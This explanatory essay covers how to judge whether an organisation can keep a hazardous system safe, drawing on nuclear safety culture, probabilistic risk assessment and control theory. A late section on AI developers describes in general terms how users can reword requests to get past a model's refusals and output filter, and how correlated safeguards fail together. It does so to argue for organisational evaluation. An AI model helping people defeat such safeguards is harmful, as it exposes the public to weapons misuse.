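# Judging whether an organisation can control and understand a high-risk system

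## What it means to judge an organisation's capacity for safety

An organisational evaluation is a structured, qualitative judgement of an organisation's ability to operate safely. An assessor from inside or outside the organisation makes this judgement by comparing the organisation with stated criteria. Most such evaluations concern safety-critical organisations. *Evaluating safety-critical organizations* (Reiman and Oedewald, 2009), a study for the Swedish nuclear regulator, defines these as organisations that must control hazards that could significantly harm the environment, the public or their own staff. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a reactor core, the gas in an oil platform's pipework or an AI model with dangerous capabilities.

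An organisation's capacity for safety is hardest to judge when nothing has gone wrong yet. A chemical plant that could kill a great many people may have run for ten years without a major accident. A regulator must still decide whether the operator may keep running it, or the company's board must decide whether the company is ready to open a second one. Both decisions depend on whether the organisation is fit to run such a plant, and the same question now arises about the companies that build the most capable AI models.

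### Why a clean record does not settle the matter

Suppose an operator's true chance of a disaster is 1 in 100 each year, independent of other years. Its chance of going ten years without a disaster is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. For an operator ten times safer, at 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance is about 99%. Even an operator at 1 in 10 a year, a risk no regulator would knowingly allow, has about a 35% chance of going ten years without a disaster.

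The regulator can therefore learn very little from ten quiet years. If she began by thinking the 1-in-100 operator and the 1-in-1,000 operator equally likely, she should now give the safer one a probability of about 52%. To rule out a yearly chance of 1 in 100 at the usual 95% confidence level, she would need 299 quiet years. Pooling the records of many similar plants would help only if the organisations running them are alike, and she is still trying to find out whether this one is like the others. The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance of disaster stays constant. Reiman and Oedewald describe a tendency for organisations to drift into a state where they have trouble identifying their own vulnerabilities. Where that has happened, the early quiet years are evidence only about the organisation as it was before the drift.

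Reiman and Oedewald think that counting smaller mishaps is a poor way to judge safety, even though there are more of them to count than major accidents. They reject the old rule of thumb that some 300 incidents precede each major accident, and they find no scientific proof that near-misses and disasters have the same causes, or that reducing near-misses reduces disasters. A major accident may be the first event in an organisation's history or the 301st. People can still learn a good deal from near-misses, but a low count does not prove that an organisation is safe.

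A good record can even make matters worse. According to the same account, complacent organisations usually have good performance figures and proud, satisfied staff, and are often very good at what they do, but their self-assessments generally fail to find their weaknesses. *A Guidebook for Evaluating Organizations in the Nuclear Industry* (Oedewald, Pietikäinen and Reiman, 2011) therefore focuses on an organisation's potential for safe performance in the future rather than on its past outcomes. Accident statistics and production figures are at best indirect evidence of that potential.

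### Control, understanding and awareness

Judging an organisation's capacity for safety would be much easier with a trustworthy probability of disaster. Probabilistic risk assessment, the standard attempt to supply one, estimates how likely an accident is by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA)*, bases the method on three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences might be. The NRC's fuller account, also titled *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, explains that a Level 1 assessment of a nuclear plant estimates how often accidents will damage the reactor core, and a Level 2 assessment starts from those accidents and estimates how often radioactivity will escape. These estimates are useful, but some of their worst limits concern the organisation that runs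 the plant.

That leaves the organisation itself to examine, and three capacities to look for in it.

- **Control** is the ability to set safe limits for a system, see where it stands against them, and act in time.
- **Understanding** is knowledge, spread through the organisation, of how the system can cause harm and what prevents it.
- **Awareness** is the habit of noticing warnings, changes and gaps in one's own knowledge soon enough to act on them.

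Control in this sense is easy to confuse with the feeling of being in control. Reiman and Oedewald list a "sense of control" among the psychological traits that an assessor should look at, meaning workers' own impression of how well they cope with the job, which may be wrong. They warn that a strong sense of control, even together with real motivation to be safe, can be dangerous in people who do not understand the hazards.

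At a public swimming pool, for example, staff disinfect the water with sodium hypochlorite and correct its pH with acid. If the two chemicals mix undiluted, they give off chlorine gas. The staff have control of the system because the manager has set limits for chlorine and acidity, the water is tested every two hours, and any lifeguard may close the pool. They also understand it, since everyone who handles the drums can explain why the two chemicals must never mix. Then a new supplier starts to deliver both chemicals in identical blue drums. Twice in a month, someone wheels the wrong drum to the tank, notices the label at the last moment, and tells it as a funny story in the staff room, but nobody records the mistake or calls the supplier.

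Every reading at that pool is within limits, and the staff would pass an exam on the chemistry, but they lack awareness. If they had been alert but lacked understanding, they might well have reported the matching drums, though only as a nuisance at stocktaking.

The funny story in the staff room is also part of the pool's safety culture, the shared values, assumptions and practices that shape how an organisation treats its hazards. Culture is separate from the three capacities, but it partly explains why an organisation has or loses them, because it determines what people there consider normal and what they think is worth mentioning.

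### How an evaluation differs from other assessments

Most organisations that run dangerous systems already undergo many kinds of assessment. Reiman and Oedewald complain that each kind covers only a part (the technology, the formal structure, the mood of the staff) and that people seldom combine the findings into a view of the whole. The kinds are easiest to tell apart by the question each answers.

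| Assessment | Question | At the swimming pool |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Does the organisation follow the rules that apply to it? | Do the log sheets show a water test every two hours? |
| Staff attitude survey | What do staff say they think and feel about safety? | Do lifeguards believe they could close the pool without getting into trouble? |
| Technical test | Does this equipment work as intended under the test conditions? | Does the dosing pump cut out when the water stops flowing? |
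| Safety case | Do the argument and evidence show that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting? | Does the written case for the chemical store hold up? |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | How likely are the accidents that analysts can foresee, and how bad would they be? | How often should the owner expect a release of gas? |
| Organisational evaluation | Can this organisation keep the system safe from now on? | Would these people notice the identical drums and act before someone filled the wrong tank? |

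An audit and an evaluation of the same organisation can give different results. *Safety Culture* (1991), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), holds that sound procedures are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. The group also expected operators to respond to any list of good practices with "But this is what we do already". An organisation that follows its procedures mechanically may pass its audit and still be unfit. Reiman and Oedewald point out that in some workplaces it is practically impossible to do the job strictly by the rules, and managers quietly let staff bend them. An auditor who finds broken rules there has found a real problem, but the cause may be the design of the work rather than careless staff.

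Surveys reveal less than their popularity suggests. Oedewald and colleagues caution that attitudes alone do not give an adequate picture of an organisation's potential for safety. One reason is that a questionnaire can reveal only the risks that staff perceive and are willing to admit. Another is that assessors, according to Reiman and Oedewald, find it easier to blame a failure on bad attitudes than on missing technical knowledge. Even in nuclear plants, where workforces are highly experienced, managers may not know that some staff misunderstand basic safety principles. The people at the swimming pool would have excellent survey results because they care about safety and would say so.

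The safety case comes closest to an organisational evaluation, since it too ends in a verdict. ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, quotes a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a particular environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to three disasters, the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical works explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, and reports that it is now used in rail, cars, aviation, medicine and defence as well as in nuclear power and oil. A safety case is about a system, but it usually assumes something about the organisation, such as that operators will answer a certain alarm within two minutes. An organisational evaluation is needed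 to judge whether they will still do so in the sixth year, after a reorganisation and two rounds of redundancies.

Reiman and Oedewald hold that an evaluation of an organisation's capacity for safety is always qualitative and can never yield a precise figure for how safe the organisation is, because no theory of behaviour in organisations predicts well enough to support one. Assessors rely partly on their own impressions, which may be wrong, but they can partly guard against this. They can state each criterion in advance as a condition the organisation must meet, with a description of what meeting it and failing it look like. They can check a finding against different kinds of evidence, such as documents, interviews and observation, which researchers call triangulation. They can also aim for an auditable judgement, written down so that a competent outsider can trace it from criterion to evidence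 to conclusion and test it.

### Where the idea came from

For a long time, engineers' work on safety focused mainly on machinery, and then on individual operators' errors. That changed after the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, which, as *Special characteristics of safety critical organizations* (Oedewald and Reiman, 2007) recounts, showed the nuclear industry that reliable technology and technical barriers were not enough. The IAEA's advisory group introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 review of Chernobyl, but left its meaning open and gave no guidance on how to assess it. Five years later, the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues at nuclear plants get, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance".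 Safety culture is intangible, but attitudes have tangible effects on what people do, so the group proposed using those effects to test what underlies them. Later IAEA wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, drops the restriction to nuclear plants.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that ran hazardous systems with very few accidents. They studied the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant, two aircraft carriers and the US air traffic control system, and called such organisations high-reliability organisations. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents, had been more pessimistic. In his 1984 theory of "normal accidents", he argued that modern industrial systems are so complex that accidents in them are nearly unavoidable.

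The disagreement matters to an assessor because the two schools can read the same fact in opposite ways. Reiman and Oedewald reproduce the political scientist Scott Sagan's comparison of how each school sees backup equipment. The Berkeley school considers it a strength, since duplication can build a reliable system out of unreliable parts. Perrow's school holds that it often causes accidents, because it makes the system more opaque and encourages people to take risks. Checking an organisation for the traits of reliable ones may also not be enough to certify it, since the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had most of those traits before it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

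Regulators wanted usable methods. Swedish rules require a nuclear operator to have an organisation that is designed to maintain safety and has adequate money and people. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority expects operators to evaluate their organisations regularly, but it did not specify how. The many existing methods for assessing organisational performance lacked an explicit focus on safety, so in 2008 the authority commissioned researchers at VTT, Finland's technical research centre, to review them and propose a framework. In 2010 the researchers tried the approach at one unit of a Nordic nuclear plant, and a practical guidebook followed. VTT has continued the work, and in 2023 it published tools for assessing, among other things, how well nuclear plants handle concerns that staff raise.

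### Who uses these judgements, and for what

Operators evaluate themselves, sometimes with outside help, to find out why a problem keeps coming back or to prepare for a merger, a new technology or a change of structure. Regulators use evaluations in their inspections and when an operator must show that a proposed reorganisation will leave it fit to run the plant. Certifying bodies use them to approve management systems. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*, the IAEA's safety culture model is meant for every organisation that deals directly or indirectly with ionising radiation, not only power stations.

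Reiman and Oedewald rank these uses of evaluation by how much they are likely to add to anyone's understanding of the organisation. The search for new vulnerabilities comes first. Justifying a structure to the regulator and certifying a management system come last, because an organisation that wants to learn is more open to surprises than one that wants approval. This is uncomfortable for regulators, whose decisions often depend on evaluations done to gain approval. It is also a reason to evaluate an organisation before a licence or certificate is at stake. Reiman and Oedewald recommend an evaluation when structures or tools change, when staff report more stress and when incidents increase, but also when work starts to become routine or when the organisation merely "feels" different to the people in it.

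## What probabilistic risk estimates leave out

To estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened, analysts break it down into smaller failures for which they have data. National Academies Press' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, which discusses a study of oil-spill risk in Alaska, sets out the usual steps. Analysts list the types of accident and the events that could start each one. They then trace the failures that could follow and estimate the probability of each, given those before it. The result is often a curve that shows the yearly probability of damage above any chosen level. The logic is sound, but the answer depends on which failures the analysts include and where they get the probabilities. Organisational failures complicate both choices.

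### Two safeguards and one lapse in maintenance

Suppose a tank of liquid ammonia has two safeguards against overfilling. A float switch closes the inlet valve when the level gets too high, and a separate sensor stops the pump if the valve stays open. Each safeguard fails on 1 in 100 demands, where a demand is any occasion when the tank would otherwise overflow. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail on 1 in 10,000 demands (1/100 × 1/100). At ten demands a year, the site should expect one overflow in 1,000 years.

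Now suppose that the maintenance manager is short of staff and sometimes lets the checks on both safeguards lapse, so that on one demand in 1,000 neither of them works. The chance of an overflow becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011,

or about 1.1 in 1,000. That is eleven times worse, and the site should now expect an overflow every 91 years. Neglect accounts for 91% of the total. If engineers made each safeguard ten times more reliable, the total would fall by only 9%, whereas halving the neglect would cut it by about 45%.

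Engineers can estimate the 1 in 100 figure by testing many switches. They have no such test for neglect, which depends on budgets, staffing and what the manager thinks she can get away with. Yet the total risk estimate changes with the figure they choose for neglect.

| How often neglect disables both safeguards | Chance of an overflow per demand | Share due to neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 in 10,000 | None |
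| 1 in 10,000 demands | 2 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 11 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 demands | 101 in 10,000 | 99% |

An analyst who leaves neglect out has in effect chosen the top row.

When a single cause disables several safeguards, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, report that mishandled dependence between events is the most common flaw they meet in probability calculations. Their most extreme example is a mechanical containment system with an estimated failure probability of 1 in 10⁷². The analysts had assumed that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. A failure probability of one in a million for each bolt would give that figure, but one badly trained fitter using the wrong torque setting could leave all twelve loose.

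### How far apart the estimates are

A well-known dispute over a risk estimate concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

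Feynman collected four estimates of the chance of failure for the main engine alone. NASA's managers gave 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer 1 in 10,000, NASA engineers at the Marshall centre 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. He based his own estimate on the test record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously some 16 times, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the chance at 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting the problems engineers already knew of.

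Solid-fuel rockets had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights. NASA officials set this record aside because those rockets carried no crew, and argued that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011, and lost two shuttles, Challenger and then Columbia. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights is about 39% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000.

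Feynman could see which parts of NASA were in trouble from how staff treated faults, a difference that a single failure probability for the whole shuttle would have hidden. When turbine blades in the engine cracked, staff stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only complete fractures. By contrast, an independent group tested each release of the flight software as a sceptical customer would, and treated any error found at that stage as very serious.

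The European ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, is a fairer test of what competent analysts can do than Challenger, because NASA's managers may have wanted a low risk estimate to protect their funding, as Feynman suspected. In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) describe how seven teams analysed the same ammonia store, which had one refrigerated tank of 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and a regulator. They all had the same documents, a visit to the site and a chance to question its staff, but each used its own methods and data. Six teams calculated probabilities, while the seventh counted how many independent safeguards would have to fail.

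For some of the eleven reference accidents, the highest and lowest estimated frequencies differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. Estimates for a broken or disconnected arm at the truck terminal ran from once in 270 years to once in nearly 7 million years. Such differences would have changed land-use decisions. If houses were kept out of the area where the yearly risk of death exceeds 1 in 100,000, the average radius of that area would have been 125 metres using one team's figures and 1,310 metres using another's.

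Some of the disagreement arose because the teams had assumed different lengths of pipe and different hours of use. When the organisers fixed these and the teams recalculated, most of the gaps shrank to a factor of between 10 and 100, but the gap for the truck arm stayed at 14,000. One team had divided that accident into four causes: a mechanical break, a truck that moves by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected one. It could find data only for the mechanical break, so it guessed the rest, and those guesses dominated its estimate. The widest remaining gap came from an attempt to include human mistakes that nobody had counted. The teams disagreed this much even though the project excluded a detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, including how well the company ran its plant.

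Analysts also tend to underestimate how wrong they may be. Lauridsen and colleagues describe an earlier European exercise in which each team's margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

Rae and colleagues conclude from ASSURANCE and two similar exercises that the claim that these estimates match real-world risk is false, because a method cannot be accurate if different people who apply it to the same plant get very different answers. They note that the answers commonly differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and sometimes by a factor of a million. The ASSURANCE recalculation weakens this conclusion slightly, because it shows that shared facts about the plant can remove part of the disagreement. The remaining disagreement is still too large for an estimate that has to fall within a factor of two of the truth.

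### Telling a better estimate from a worse one

Rae and colleagues think probabilistic risk assessment probably helps people design safer systems when they do it well, and they want to improve it rather than abolish it. They propose a maturity model that sorts known flaws into levels by how badly each can undermine an assessment. To reach a level, an assessment must be free of every flaw in the levels below it.

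| Level | State of the assessment | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One: unrepeatable | An outsider cannot reconstruct what the analysts did | The report does not describe the boundary of the system |
| Two: invalid | Errors in the analysis greatly outweigh the uncertainty under study | The analysts ignore organisational failures |
| Three: valid but inaccurate | Errors are about as large as the uncertainty under study | The analysts wrongly treat failures as independent |
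| Four: accurate but challengeable | Competent people still disagree because data or science run out | Experts dispute how far to extrapolate the data |

There is also an ideal level above these, which no real assessment can reach.

On this scale, a risk assessment that leaves out the organisation is invalid unless the analysts say that the organisation is outside its scope. The omission is common. Rae and colleagues examined nine published peer reviews and found it criticised in four, which concerned a biohazard facility, a waste landfill, the first big American study of reactor accidents and the space shuttle. They also cite Suokas and Pyy, who compared hazard analyses of several chemical plants with the incidents that later happened there. The analysts were best at foreseeing physical failures and worst at foreseeing management and design problems.

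The model has weaknesses that Rae and colleagues partly admit. They assigned flaws to levels by their own judgement and call the result a hypothesis. False independence is at Level Three, among flaws that supposedly distort a result without dominating it, although it produced their own figure of 1 in 10⁷². Their check that the list was complete is somewhat circular, because they added a new entry whenever a source mentioned a flaw they had missed. The model is still the most useful checklist of its kind here, and a reviewer can stop at the lowest level where she finds a serious problem.

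### Turning management into a multiplier

If neglect can dominate the result, an obvious remedy is to measure the quality of management and include it in the calculation. Analysts usually take failure rates for pipes and vessels from the pooled records of many sites, so two sites with identical equipment get identical rates even if only one company trains its operators.

In *A Comparative Study of the Management Effectiveness* (1992), Williams and Hurst tried to correct this with an audit called MANAGER. Williams worked for a safety consultancy and Hurst for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The assessor asks questions on twelve topics, such as written procedures, maintenance, training and the handling of changes, and converts her judgement into a multiplier. An average plant gets 1, the best possible plant 0.1 and the worst 100. The analyst then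 multiplies the standard failure rate by that number. If a type of pipe breaks once in 100,000 years on average, the estimate for a plant with a multiplier of 10 is one break in 10,000 years.

Williams and Hurst compared two recently privatised companies that stored chlorine in nearly identical plants close to houses and schools. Company A scored 0.9 and Company B 1.7, so B's plant should be about 1.9 times as dangerous. The yearly individual risk fell to 1 in 100,000 at 290 metres from A's better-managed plant and at 400 metres from B's, so planners would have to restrict nearly twice the area around B's.

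The companies handed over their injury figures only afterwards. B's injury rate was 36% to 44% higher than A's in all three periods. Williams and Hurst thought this highly compatible with their prediction. The direction was right, but the ratio was about 1.4 rather than the predicted 1.9, and with only two companies, a random guess would get the direction right half the time. The comparison also used workplace injuries rather than chlorine releases. Williams and Hurst had no major accidents to compare, so they suggested that injuries might stand in for them. They based this on the accident triangle, a rule of thumb about minor and major accidents that Reiman and Oedewald reject.

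The size of the multiplier is even harder to defend than its direction. Williams and Hurst chose a thousandfold range because failure rates for similar components vary by about a factor of 1,000, and because a review had found that better management might have prevented, or safely contained, over 80% of pipe and vessel failures. But components also fail at different rates because they carry different substances, are of different ages, or belong to companies that define "failure" differently. The study does not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of management.

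The ammonia tank also shows that an average over twelve topics is a poor way to find a single weakness that disables everything at once. Neglect there made an overflow eleven times more likely, so the right multiplier would be 11, but the worst multiplier any plant had received in some fifty audits was 8. An assessor at the tank might find good procedures, a decent training programme and one overstretched maintenance manager, and score the site at 1.5.

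Anderson, in *European State-of-the-Art Research*, describes a later project, I-Risk, which began in 1995 and replaced the single multiplier with links between particular management tasks and particular technical quantities. For example, the supply of competent staff and correct spare parts affects how long a broken safeguard stays out of service. This is much closer to how neglect causes damage, but it gave auditors over 8,000 possible points to assess. For a trial at a Dutch refinery, the team cut these to fewer than 500, then found during the audit that about 120 might be enough. After 19 interviews in three days, they could not yet say how much management raised or lowered the refinery's risk.

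### Tracing an accident back to management

Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996) argue in *The SAM Framework* that classical risk analysis concentrates on the physical system and does not explicitly connect the performance of components to the organisation. The System-Action-Management (SAM) approach makes this connection in three steps. Analysts first model the physical accident, then identify the decisions and actions that change the probabilities in that model, and finally identify the management factors that influence those decisions and actions.

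National Academies Press gives the example of a ship that loses power and runs aground. Poor maintenance makes a loss of power more likely, and a tight budget makes poor maintenance more likely. Some invented figures show how the calculation runs. Suppose a well-maintained ship loses power on 1 voyage in 10,000 and a badly maintained one on 1 in 1,000. With a generous budget, 10% of ships are badly maintained, and the chance of losing power is

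0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00019.

With a tight budget, 30% are badly maintained, and the same calculation gives a risk of 0.00037. The budget cut has nearly doubled the risk, and anyone who doubts this can see which figure to dispute.

That is an advantage over an audit score. SAM can also represent a common cause, because it can link one management decision to several failures. It avoids the popular assumption that human error causes 80% of accidents and technical failure 20%. National Academies Press rejects this rule because the share varies between systems, and because nearly every failure can eventually be traced to a human decision.

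Estimates of how management affects risk still rest mostly on judgement. *Human and management factors in probabilistic risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell and Murphy, 1996) applies SAM to the Piper Alpha oil platform, the shuttle's heat shield and the risks to patients under anaesthesia. It describes the links between the three parts of the model as "coarsely quantified", most often from expert opinion. *Methodological developments for probabilistic risk analyses of socio-technical systems* (Léger, Weber and colleagues, 2009) joins technical, human and organisational factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that a computer can update together. It describes each human action by nine factors, including delegation, training and experience. The network keeps the calculations consistent, but someone still has to estimate how much a lapse in training changes the chance that a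 fitter makes a mistake.

### Are organisations too complex for this?

Le Coze had worked in technical risk assessment, safety auditing and accident investigation when he wrote *Are organisations too complex to be integrated in technical risk assessment* (2005). He sees a basic difficulty in methods that join a model of the plant to a model of the organisation. In his view, technical methods generally assume a deterministic world, while organisations and major accidents are complex systems that need a different framework, drawn partly from the social sciences.

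A maintenance manager at the ammonia tank may well skip a check because nothing has gone wrong for a year, or because an auditor has just praised her department. A float switch, by contrast, does not become less reliable because the pump next to it has run without faults for a year. The manager's behaviour depends on the results of her earlier behaviour and on what other people make of them, so a failure rate measured last year may not apply this year. Reiman and Oedewald similarly complain that assessors often treat factors such as training, motivation and responsibilities as separate when each affects the others.

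This is a strong argument against a precise multiplier, but a weaker one against a rough figure that an analyst uses to test a conclusion. An analyst can work out without a theory of organisations that neglect on one demand in 1,000 would matter more than both safeguards together, and the site can use that result to decide where to look. Le Coze wants to connect the work of analysts and social scientists to improve audits.

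### What defenders of the numbers say

The nuclear engineer George Apostolakis published a well-known defence of probabilistic risk assessment in 2004. According to Rae and colleagues, he argued that trying to quantify risk helps people to rank scenarios, communicate, combine knowledge from different disciplines and see where they need more research. He chose not to defend the total risk figure. He also thought it a virtue that some assessments left out software, since no valid model of software failure existed.

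ASSURANCE gives some support to the claim about ranking. The six teams that calculated probabilities disagreed widely about how often each accident would happen, but they largely agreed on which were most likely and fully agreed on which were least likely. The seventh team, which counted safeguards without asking how good each one was, could reach completely different conclusions. But a ranking can only include what the analysts put into it. At the ammonia tank, six teams could agree that the float switch is the weaker safeguard and all overlook the maintenance manager.

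Using numbers also makes assumptions visible. If an analyst writes "1 in 1,000" next to "both safeguards neglected", a colleague can ask where the figure came from and what happens if it is ten times higher. "Maintenance is generally adequate" is much harder to challenge. But the assumptions may not reach the person who decides. Rae and colleagues imagine an analyst who reports a risk of 1 in 100 million a year if the failure rates hold and the model is correct, and an audience that hears only "1 in 100 million a year".

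Nobody has properly tested whether estimating risk probabilistically makes systems safer than cheaper methods would. Rae and colleagues found practitioners who believed that it did, but no controlled comparison. They also warn that many of the same flaws affect qualitative assessments, so a flawed estimate doesn't prove that a qualitative assessment would have been better.

### What is different about AI

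An AI developer, a company that trains and operates the most capable AI models, can do the same calculation. Suppose it trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons and adds a separate program that blocks dangerous answers. In tests, each safeguard misses 1 dangerous request in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000.

A failure rate measured in tests is a reasonable starting point for estimating the risk of a leak from an ammonia tank, because nobody is normally searching for a weak point in the valve. It is less useful for an AI model, because people who want help with a weapon can keep rewording their request. Even if each attempt had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, someone who made 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse and share it, and the rate measured in tests no longer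 describes the chance that a request will succeed.

The two safeguards may not be independent either. If one team built both using the same collection of dangerous requests, both safeguards will tend to miss whatever the collection lacks. A rushed release can cut short the testing of both, just as a shortage of staff disabled both safeguards on the tank.

Analysts of chemical plants can draw on decades of records about pipes that have changed little, but developers replace their models within months, and a failure rate measured on one model may not hold for the next. The harm a model can do is also harder to bound. The refrigerated tank in the ASSURANCE exercise held 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, so the teams could at least agree on how much could escape. A model has no comparable stock of hazardous material to measure, and the damage it can do depends partly on what its users already know and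 own.

Some measurements remain useful, such as how often a safeguard fails on a stated set of tests or how many minutes staff take to respond to an alert. But an estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe would have to combine these measurements with guesses about attackers, future models and the developer's discipline, and the guesses would probably dominate the estimate, as they did for the truck arm.

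### Choosing between a number and a judgement

Rae and colleagues offer a good test: a decision can rest on a risk estimate alone only if the possible error is smaller than the gap between the estimate and the limit. If the limit for an aircraft system is 10 dangerous faults in 10 million flight hours and the estimate is 8, an error of more than 2 could lead an assessor to pass an unsafe system. The assessor should apply the same test to the organisation. She can run the calculation with the lowest and highest figures for neglect that nobody can rule out and see whether the decision changes.

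If the decision stays the same and the technical figures come from good records of similar equipment, she can rely on the number. If the decision changes, she needs both a number and a judgement, and the number should be stated with the condition it depends on. For the ammonia tank, that means saying that an overflow will happen on about 1 in 10,000 demands as long as neglect almost never disables both safeguards. She needs an organisational evaluation to judge whether the company can maintain that condition. If the limit were 1 overflow in 1,000 demands, permission to operate would depend on that judgement, because the tank passes if neglect disables both safeguards on 1 demand in 10,000 and fails if it does so on 1 in 1,000.

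When the largest contributions to a risk estimate are all guesses, the assessor should not give a total. She should judge the organisation against stated criteria and separately report whatever she could measure, with the conditions of each test. The largest contributions are currently all guesses for the worst accidents an AI developer could cause.

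## Choosing criteria for control, understanding and awareness

If an assessor asks managers whether they control their plant, understand it and would notice trouble in time, they will say yes to all three. She needs narrower questions and a reason for choosing them. Control engineering is a good source of both, because engineers have long had to specify what it takes to keep a system within limits.

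A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the set temperature and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. Engineers call this closed-loop feedback control. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, apply the idea to whole organisations. They argue that technology and markets now change too quickly for companies to stay safe by correcting whatever caused the last accident, so managers must instead keep comparing the state of the plant with the conditions under which it is safe.

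Those conditions make up the plant's design envelope, the range within which its designers have shown it can operate safely. According to Rasmussen and Svedung, most major accidents, including Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas leak and the Zeebrugge ferry capsizing, happened because organisations ran their systems outside the design envelope under severe pressure to cut costs. If they are right, an assessor who has no trustworthy accident probability can still usefully measure the margin between the plant's actual state and the edge of the envelope.

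### What a decision maker needs

Rasmussen and Svedung begin with objectives and limits. Objectives change as they pass down an organisation, because people at each level interpret them for their own work. A board may tell a plant manager to run safely and profitably, and by the time this reaches a fitter it may have become "get the pump back by Friday". An assessor should find out whether people at each level know the limits on their own decisions and learn of changes to objectives, and whether senior managers learn of changes in conditions on the ground.

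Safeguards are easy to lose when several people share them. At Clapham Junction in London, a technician, his supervisor and an engineer were each supposed to check new signal wiring independently. Staff were short and schedules tight, so the supervisor helped with the wiring instead. He and the engineer stopped making independent checks, and the technician checked his work as he went rather than making a separate final check. Each change saved time, but together they removed all three safeguards. In December 1988, a wiring fault there led to a collision that killed 35 people.

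Decision makers also need to know the system's current state in terms they can compare with the limit. If the limit for a vessel is 8 bar and the daily report gives its pressure as "normal", a manager cannot tell whether the pressure is 5 bar or 7.9 bar. Rasmussen and Svedung write, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Managers usually have precise figures for cost and output, so vague reporting on safety puts safety at a disadvantage whenever the three conflict.

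Capability depends partly on how quickly an organisation can act. If a chemical reaction runs out of control 20 minutes after the first alarm, but the shift leader needs 30 minutes to get permission to stop it, the company does not control that reaction, however good its instruments are.

Capability also depends on knowledge, so decision makers should know every relevant hazard, which actions affect it and how the plant will respond. This knowledge matters more where the law leaves the details to companies. American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write a detailed workplace standard, so US law also gives employers a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. Managers have to work out what this duty requires at their own plant.

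An assessor who watches only routine work can easily overrate how well people understand the system. Rasmussen and Svedung explain that experienced people rarely analyse a familiar situation. Instead, they use a single cue to choose among a few usual actions. This is fast and nearly always right, but it fails when a fault or a modification makes the cue misleading. They then have to reason from a mental picture of how the plant works, which a person may lack even after years of doing the job well.

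The same habit explains why capable people may not be aware that they need to act. Experts look for information that helps them choose between options they already have in mind, and they tend not to read messages they don't think they need. Rasmussen and Svedung illustrate this with the sociologist Andrew Hopkins's study of the Moura coal mine in Australia, where an explosion killed 11 miners in 1994. The mine had a contract to supply a new power station from a fixed date, and its managers got into the habit of dismissing evidence of danger. They trusted personal experience most, then word of mouth, and written reports least. This ranking was official policy, set out in the mine's quality assurance system. When managers decided to seal off part of the mine earlier than planned, nobody told the miners, because the manager assumed they would hear about it by word of mouth.

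At a mine like that, an assessor who checked only whether warnings reached the manager's desk would find that they did. She should also ask which warnings would interrupt him.

Finally, decision makers must be committed to staying within the limits even when this goes against their own interests. Rasmussen and Svedung point out that a young chief executive may plan her career a few years ahead, while the company must keep an accident at a given plant to no more than once in 10,000 to 100,000 years. If the accident happens once in 10,000 years on average, a chief executive who stays for five years has a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing it. If she cuts maintenance and makes it ten times more likely, the chance during her tenure is still only 1 in 200, so self-interest gives her little reason to spend money on maintenance.

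Rasmussen and Svedung acknowledge that measuring the margin to the boundaries of safe operation is realistic only if the designers defined those boundaries adequately. Their method is much better at detecting a company that is drifting towards a known boundary than one that has overlooked a boundary altogether.

### Six criteria from the Finnish researchers

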